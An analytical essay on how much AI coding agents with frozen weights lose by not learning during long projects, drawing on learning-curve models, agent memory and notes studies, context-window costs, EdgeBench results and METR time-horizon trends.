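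On a project, the next task is usually different from the last. *CoReMem* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work through a series of tasks on the same program, where each task starts from the code left by the previous one. It tested four existing kinds of memory, including the full history of earlier tasks. None reduced both the number of steps an agent took and the total tokens it used, including those used to write and manage the memory.

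Li and colleagues then removed one part of the history at a time to see which parts saved work on the next task. The useful parts were mainly the commands the agent had run and the code it had read. Removing its reasoning added no steps. A short note listing code locations and test commands saved as many steps as the full history, at 6% of the size. Agents in these experiments rarely needed the reasoning on the very next task, but it may still be useful elsewhere.

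Training an agent to use such notes helped further. A medium-sized model solved 25.7% of the tasks with the notes and the training, against 21.0% with neither, and took 17% fewer steps. The training changed the model's weights, so the gain didn't come from the notes alone.

Notes can also be useless or harmful. Many software projects now include a file of instructions for agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed these instructions, ran more tests and read more files, which raised costs, but the instruction files did not give them an effective overview of the code. Some agents searched for the file and read it several times even though it was already in their context. *REM* (2026) found that stored experience helped agents of middling ability but lowered the strongest agents' scores by several points, so k was negative for the strongest agents.

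A single value of k also hides the difference between what the notes cover and what they leave out. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) compares agents with and without a note about the code they had written in earlier rounds. Agents with the note opened 13.5 files per round, compared with 27.7 for those without it, and reused more of their own code. But they overlooked more of the project's existing code, because the note didn't mention it and they had stopped exploring, so their k was low for that code even though it was high for their own.

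### The cost of re-reading

An agent must also spend part of each session reading its notes and finding its place again. If this takes a fraction c of its working time, the loss becomes

Loss = 1 − (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − k) × share due to learning]

The table shows what this gives for the developer's curve if notes preserve 80% of what she learns and re-reading, in the cases where it takes time, uses a tenth of the agent's time.

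| Length of project | No notes | Notes, no cost of reading | Notes, with the cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 weeks | 32% | 6% | 16% |
| 13 weeks | 49% | 10% | 19% |
| 26 weeks | 55% | 11% | 20% |

In the first week, the notes save no more time than they take, because there is little to preserve yet. Over six months, they remove most of the loss. Session length matters as much as note length, since five minutes of reading takes up 8% of a one-hour session but only 1% of an eight-hour one.

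Nobody has measured c directly, but token counts give some idea of it. In *SWE-Pruner* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 76.1% of its tokens reading files while repairing bugs. Any plausible c is far lower, because even an agent with a perfect memory would have needed to do most of that reading.

Repeated actions are a better guide. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) reports that 14% of an agent's actions on the second and third tasks in a project repeated something from an earlier task in the same project, and that the proportion then rose. By comparison, 7% of the agent's actions matched its history in a different project, and these were mostly general set-up and testing commands. So perhaps half of the early repetition was specific to the project, and good notes might have made some of it unnecessary.

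Reading everything again can work as well as notes if the project is small. Sehgal and colleagues also gave the second model the entire program at once, and it found the cause in 14 of 16 attempts, the same rate as with notes. But each attempt used 164,000 tokens, compared with 43,000 for a whole session with notes. The web framework Django, at 6.2 million tokens, would have been too large for the model's context window.

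People also lose time when they restart work. In the recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, skilled people spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection. *The Use of Learning Curve Models for Prediction of Batch Production Performance* (Towill, 1985) found that factory workers' performance slipped between batches, which added significantly to manufacturing time. If the developer's curve comes from real output records, it already includes such losses, so only the agent's additional re-reading belongs in c.

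Starting afresh also has benefits. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) gave agents many hours to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy. Some agents continued one long conversation, while others periodically handed their code to a new session with an empty context. The new sessions made faster early progress on all three programs tested, with two generations of OpenAI's models. Agents in long conversations tended to keep making small changes to the same code without improving it much, so starting a new session was worth the time it spent reading.

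### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats output as accumulating steadily, so it may not show that a project would fail altogether, as the billing system would without a working design for refunds. Suppose the design requires someone who has reached 90% of the plateau, as the developer does in nine weeks. This uses productivity as a measure of understanding, which is a simplification. An agent whose notes preserve 80% of what she learns can never rise above 88% of the plateau, so it never produces the design, even though its loss over six months by the formula is only 11%.

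A failed task can also cost more than a successful one. In *TokenEconomizer*, 10 of 60 tasks failed, and those 10 accounted for 32% of the spending. Counting partial success can also overstate how much work gets finished. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests AI agents on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels. The best system cleared 47.7% of the levels but completed all five in only 23.3% of the tasks. Its output was nearly half of the work if unfinished tasks are worth something to the client, and less than a quarter otherwise.

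The formula can also overstate the handicap. If the new billing system consists of 100 ordinary jobs, the developer finishes in about 13 weeks and the twin in 25. If the deadline is six months away, both deliver on time, and the developer's finishing early matters only if the company has other work for her.

Early mistakes can also affect the rest of the project. Suppose that each week of work at the developer's first-day standard leaves errors that slow all later work by 3%, and that she makes fewer of them as she approaches the plateau. Over six months, her errors do about as much damage as five weeks of work at that standard, while the twin's do 26 weeks' worth. Counting this damage raises the share of output due to learning from 55% to about 64%.

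Agents do leave such problems behind. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* found that when agents rewrote something the program already contained, both versions stayed in it, and the duplication carried over into later rounds. METR's tasks would mostly miss this effect, since Kwa and colleagues say that very few of them penalize single mistakes and that mistakes often have worse consequences in real work.

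The formula also leaves out the help an agent needs from people. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models this human effort mathematically. If an agent does not learn during a task, the effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. If it did learn, the effort of telling it what to do might grow only with the logarithm of the size. For example, an agent that asks its manager ten questions every week will have asked 260 after six months. If it instead asked 10/n questions in week n, it would have asked about 39. The human effort has no upper limit, whereas the share of output due to learning cannot exceed 1 − s.

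Finally, dividing a project among several people changes how much each of them learns. One developer finishes about 210 jobs in 24 weeks, and 54% of them are due to learning. Six developers who start together and work for four weeks provide the same labour but finish only 141 jobs, of which 32% are due to learning. Dividing the work therefore reduces the handicap of an agent that doesn't learn, mainly by making the people less productive. If each developer had less of the system to understand, they might all reach the plateau sooner and recover some of the lost output. But if the company gives each part to a specialist who already knows it, the agent competes with veterans, and the relevant gap is 1 − s.

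A company could divide the work among copies of an agent in the same way, so that each has less to read and remember. Lyu and colleagues tested this by letting a main agent delegate parts of a program to other agents working in parallel. On randomly chosen tasks, this raised the share of tests the program passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks in one of the two sets, partly because using helpers led to more checking. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent achieved most of that gain for much less money when one sentence told it to examine the working copy before starting.

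## How much of the handicap agents with fixed weights already recover

The developer's twin never gets faster because she keeps only her finished work. An agent with frozen weights can keep much more. Suppose an agent working on the billing system finds that the oldest of the six systems rounds refunds down to a whole dollar. The discovery stays in its context window for the rest of that session. For later sessions, the agent can write the rule in a notes file, or build it into a small program that converts refunds so that it doesn't have to remember the rule. It can also write a test that fails whenever new code gets the rounding wrong.

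A note helps only if a later session reads it and sees that it applies, whereas a test that enforces a rule helps even an agent that has never come across the rule. But programs and tests can hold only what somebody can state exactly. They can't hold a sense of which changes the accounts department will object to, so the agent has to keep whatever it can of that in notes or in its context window.

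### How much experience fits in a context window

A simple calculation suggests that a context window could hold a whole job. If a worker takes in 30,000 tokens a day, a window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days. That is longer than the ramp-up on even the large project Zhou and Mockus studied, if we measure ramp-up by their plain count of tasks.

Thirty thousand tokens is about 22,000 words, a plausible amount for a person to read, hear and write in a day. An agent gets through that much faster. In the experiment by Sehgal and colleagues, a single debugging session took 43,000 tokens even with good notes. The 500-day figure therefore holds only if the agent keeps selected observations and discards most of what it reads. The work must also be mostly text. Patel notes in his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that one hour of video takes up around a million tokens, so the same window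 would hold only 15 hours of it. The model must also be able to use everything in its window. Sceptics have doubted that models make good use of more than a few hundred thousand tokens, or about ten days at this rate.

Some current models have windows of a million tokens, which would fill up in 33 days. An agent that kept only notes would take longer to fill the window. If it left half the window free for the day's work and added 10,000 tokens of notes a day, it would run out of room after 50 days. To last through a six-month project, with about 130 working days, it would have to keep to 3,800 tokens a day. That is nearly 3,000 words, and few employees learn that much reusable information in a day.

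Long contexts also take up a lot of computer memory. Patel calculates how much for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. While running, the model stores 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token in its context. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes and result from training on 15 trillion tokens, or 0.075 bits per token. By this measure, the model uses about 35 million times as much memory for a token in context as for a token in training.

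At that rate, 15 million tokens of context would need 4.8 terabytes of memory, 34 times as much as the model needs. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a large server rack, has about 14 terabytes of fast memory and could hold the experience of only two such workers.

But the ratio of 35 million compares storage, and it greatly exaggerates the difference in what the model has learned. A token's text takes up only a few bytes, so most of the 320 kilobytes must be the model's own processing of that text. The figure of 0.075 bits is an average over training text that repeats the same facts and patterns many times. Patel himself says that many ideas for compacting the stored context already work. Notes on a disk avoid the storage problem until the agent reads them, since 15 million tokens of plain text take up only about 60 megabytes.

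Updating the weights would also save memory, but the deployed example Patel gives, Cursor's model for predicting edits, is a single model that learns from all its users. Cost is one obstacle to giving each customer a separate model, because a provider saves money by serving many customers at once with the same weights. It could instead train a small add-on for each customer, perhaps a hundredth of the model's size, but it might have to retrain it for every new release.

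Patel also describes a more speculative method he calls "dreaming", in which the model would build a simulation of its workplace and practise there, so that it learned more from a little real experience. The program EfficientZero does something similar with Atari games, though nobody has a comparable simulation of a workplace such as an insurance company. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, EfficientZero would probably beat a person who had also had two hours, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one.

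An agent on a long project may still get new weights, because AI companies release new models every few months. Halfway through the billing project, the insurance company could switch to a more capable model and give it the old model's notes. The new model's weights would contain nothing about the project, but output would still rise.

### What agents learn during a run

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, provides the most direct evidence on how much agents improve with experience. Its 134 long tasks include scientific analysis, large changes to software, machine-checked proofs, games, and professional work in areas such as finance and law. Experts' recorded effort averaged 57.2 hours per task, with a maximum of 320. Each agent had at least 12 hours and could test its work any number of times. It could also submit versions to a separate judge, which scored them against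 hidden criteria and sent back feedback.

The researchers ran five models three times on each task. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. The last two hours added only 0.4 points. All five models' average scores closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the best score after t hours, S_max is the level at which the curve flattens, t_mid is the time needed to reach half that level, and β sets how steep the rise is. The curve also fitted a smaller set of runs that lasted 72 hours. As with the power law of practice, much of the smoothness comes from averaging. Single runs had long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks, and the fit improved steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks.

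This shape resembles Greenblatt's description of an agent whose understanding grows very quickly and then levels off. However, a rising score does not prove that the agent is learning, because the twin's finished jobs also accumulate, and an agent that makes many attempts will sometimes get a better result by luck.

The researchers therefore compared two ways of using 12 hours on 17 of the tasks, both with Opus 4.8. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files, its feedback and the history of what it had tried. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, with everything erased between them, and only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1, so about 16% of the continuous runs' score depended on what the agent kept.

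That 16% is a poor estimate of the effect of learning alone. The separate attempts lost their half-finished work as well as their lessons, whereas the twin keeps her work, so the figure may be too high. But six fresh starts also give six chances to get lucky, which hides some of the benefit of experience. The result still shows that agents with fixed weights can use what happens to them over several hours.

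In another run, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave that physicists detected. It submitted 224 versions, and only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. When its general improvements stopped working, it used the judge's separate scores for each part to find the weakest one, the calculation of how the wave's source had moved. It worked on that part for about an hour, and 17 submissions raised its score from 64 to 89. Later it left that calculation alone and fixed the remaining errors, which only makes sense for an agent with a record of what has already worked.

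The researchers also tested Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context window of either 200,000 or a million tokens. Both versions could keep files and summaries. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Files and summaries therefore didn't fully replace a long context. But the gap shrank slightly during the run, and it should have grown if the agent with the smaller window had been losing more and more of what it learned.

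Newer models also learn faster during a run. On 18 tasks where every model's first attempt scored about 7 points, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained roughly eight times as much in two hours as GPT-5-Codex, released the previous September. The researchers estimate that this learning speed doubles about every three months, though 18 tasks are not many and the doubling can't continue for long on a scale that ends at 100. The improvement is still the kind Greenblatt expects from training models to work out unfamiliar situations quickly.

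*EdgeBench* has no learning curves for people on the same tasks, so it doesn't show whether a human expert would also level off or would still be finding improvements in the fifth week. Its tasks also allow unfinished work to be scored at any hour, which most projects don't. An insurance company, for example, has to wait until the accounts department closes its books to find out whether its refund design is good.

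### How long a task agents can finish

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, gives METR's latest time horizons. According to Faisal, the update added tasks far longer than the original ones, and the 50% horizon is now about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On a one-week project the twin produces only 12% less than the developer, so agents have only just reached the length at which learning on the job starts to matter much.

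The horizons are imprecise, particularly for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). There are few very long tasks, and many of them have human times that are only guesses. In the 228-task set that METR used until this spring, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 29% of the human times were an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement. The horizons also depend on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

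ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. If METR's human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. That is about as large as the twin's whole handicap over six months, a factor of 2.2. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A learning handicap would therefore be hard to detect in the level of the horizons and easier to detect as a bend in the trend.

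Agents do much worse on companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls the company's system a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

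If agents succeed on about half of the tasks of that length, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is around three hours, or less than a tenth of a working week. The horizon may be this short because agents lack the staff's familiarity with the work. If OpenAI's staff judged the length of each task by their own speed, the times are those of insiders, and the outside contractors in METR's comparison needed about ten times as long as insiders. But vague instructions or a greater need for judgement could also shorten the horizon.

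Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success. He uses an index of general ability to estimate METR's horizon for the models that OpenAI and Google use internally, and his estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. From his numbers, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work works out to about 12 minutes. Lack of learning can't easily explain a factor of 33, since the developer's twin is never more than 2.5 times slower than the developer. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses.

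Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees.

In July 2026 METR also proposed a measure that accounts for cost, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve equal improvements on the same problem. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two regular contributors, it estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work and costs roughly $2,500. Even when the agents spent more than $10,000 on a run, their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000, which would pay for about 20 hours of a contributor's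 time.

We would expect this pattern from a worker who starts fast and then stops learning, but it could also arise if agents are good at finding only certain kinds of improvement and run out of them. The comparison is hard for the agents, because regular contributors are veterans of this program and the agents paid for many experiments. It is also out of date. In November, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well on a budget version of the same contest.

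### Converting the handicap into delay

Because horizons double at a fairly steady rate, we can express a handicap as the time AI progress would need to make up for it. In one version of METR's method that Nguyen and Fithian describe, an agent's success depends on the length of the task as follows:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At the horizon H, p is 50%, so log₂(H) = α/β. If being unable to learn makes every task as hard for the agent as one f times as long, the horizon falls from H to H/f, and recovering it takes log₂(f) doublings. When f is 2, that is one doubling, which takes 3.6 months at the current rate.

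The table applies this to some of the handicaps calculated earlier. The last column uses a doubling time of seven months, close to METR's original estimate of the long-run trend, in case progress slows.

| Handicap | Output lost | f | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's curve over six months, with notes that preserve 80% and take time to read | 20% | 1.25 | 0.3 | 1 month | 2 months |
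| Expert newcomer (s = 0.5, τ = 6 weeks) over six months, without notes | 44% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3 months | 6 months |
| The developer's twin over six months | 55% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Twin of a newcomer who is nearly useless at first, over six months | 76% | 4.2 | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| METR's contractors compared with maintainers | 90% | 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |

If the lack of learning only makes an agent slower, these delays are upper limits, because a horizon measures success, not speed. An agent that took 2.2 times as long as the developer but delivered working code would have the same horizon as one that needed no extra time, so its delay would be zero. If the lack of learning makes some tasks impossible, like the refund design for the twin, the delay could be longer than the table shows.

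Some doublings are also easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so a horizon could rise quickly through that range without much new ability. For longer tasks, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. The conversion should therefore work better for long projects, although there are few on which to check it.

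The twin's handicap grows with the length of the project, from a factor of 1.14 over one week to 2.2 over six months, although the table uses a fixed factor for each handicap. METR's agents have always had frozen weights, so its published horizons already include whatever handicap applies to tasks of up to a week. Only the growth in the handicap beyond one week would slow the trend.

If the twin's handicap did not grow, the horizon would need 4.7 doublings to go from one week to six months, which would take 17 months at the current rate. The growing handicap adds nearly one more doubling, which brings the total to a little over 20 months. After that, the trend would return almost to its old slope, because the developer has nearly reached her plateau and the factor can never exceed 2.5.

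If people never reach a plateau, the delay keeps growing. Suppose their output per day rises with the power law used for the clerk who checks claim forms, where c is 0.3. The agent's handicap on long projects then grows roughly in proportion to t^0.3. Each doubling of the horizon takes 1.3 times as much progress as on the original trend, so the doubling time lengthens from 3.6 to 4.7 months and stays there. It would take about 22 months for the horizon to reach six months.

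Neither kind of bend has appeared yet. Faisal gives a doubling time of about four months for the earlier chart, so the trend has, if anything, become slightly steeper. But a one-week horizon is too short to tell these cases apart, for the same reason that an employer could not tell after two weeks which of the two curves the clerk was on.

### Splitting a project into shorter pieces

A six-month project needs a six-month horizon only if a single worker has to do all of it. Suppose the insurance company hired a series of skilled people who each worked on the billing system for a week, wrote notes and left. If they could finish it, agents with a one-week horizon might too. On this view, the horizon an agent needs is the shortest time each person could stay and still have the series finish the project, and for much software that could be days.

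The relay would use far more labour than one developer staying six months, but agents are cheap and fast enough that this may not matter. They also pick up the state of a project unusually quickly from a clear written record. The large software projects that Greenblatt tried fit this description.

Splitting a long task works only if somebody can check the pieces. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each of 26 week-long pieces, the chance that it completes all of them at the first attempt is one in 67 million. Even at 90% per piece, the chance is only 6%. With a reliable test for every piece, the agent could retry after each failure, and at 50% per piece it would need an average of 52 attempts in all. That assumes every retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest otherwise, because the model failed some tasks every time.

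Dividing work into very short pieces also wastes effort, because each new worker has to get familiar with the project first, as METR's outside contractors did. An agent reads faster than a contractor, but it has to do some version of this every time it starts afresh.

Some work is also hard to split. Whoever divides up the billing project has to decide where one piece ends and the next begins, and how each can depend on the others. Doing that well requires understanding how refunds pass through all six older systems, which is what the developer spends her first two months learning. A bad division might go unnoticed for weeks, until pieces that each passed their own tests failed to work together. The company could have her learn the systems and design the refund records herself, then give the remaining pieces to agents, but it would still need one person who stayed long enough to learn the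 systems.
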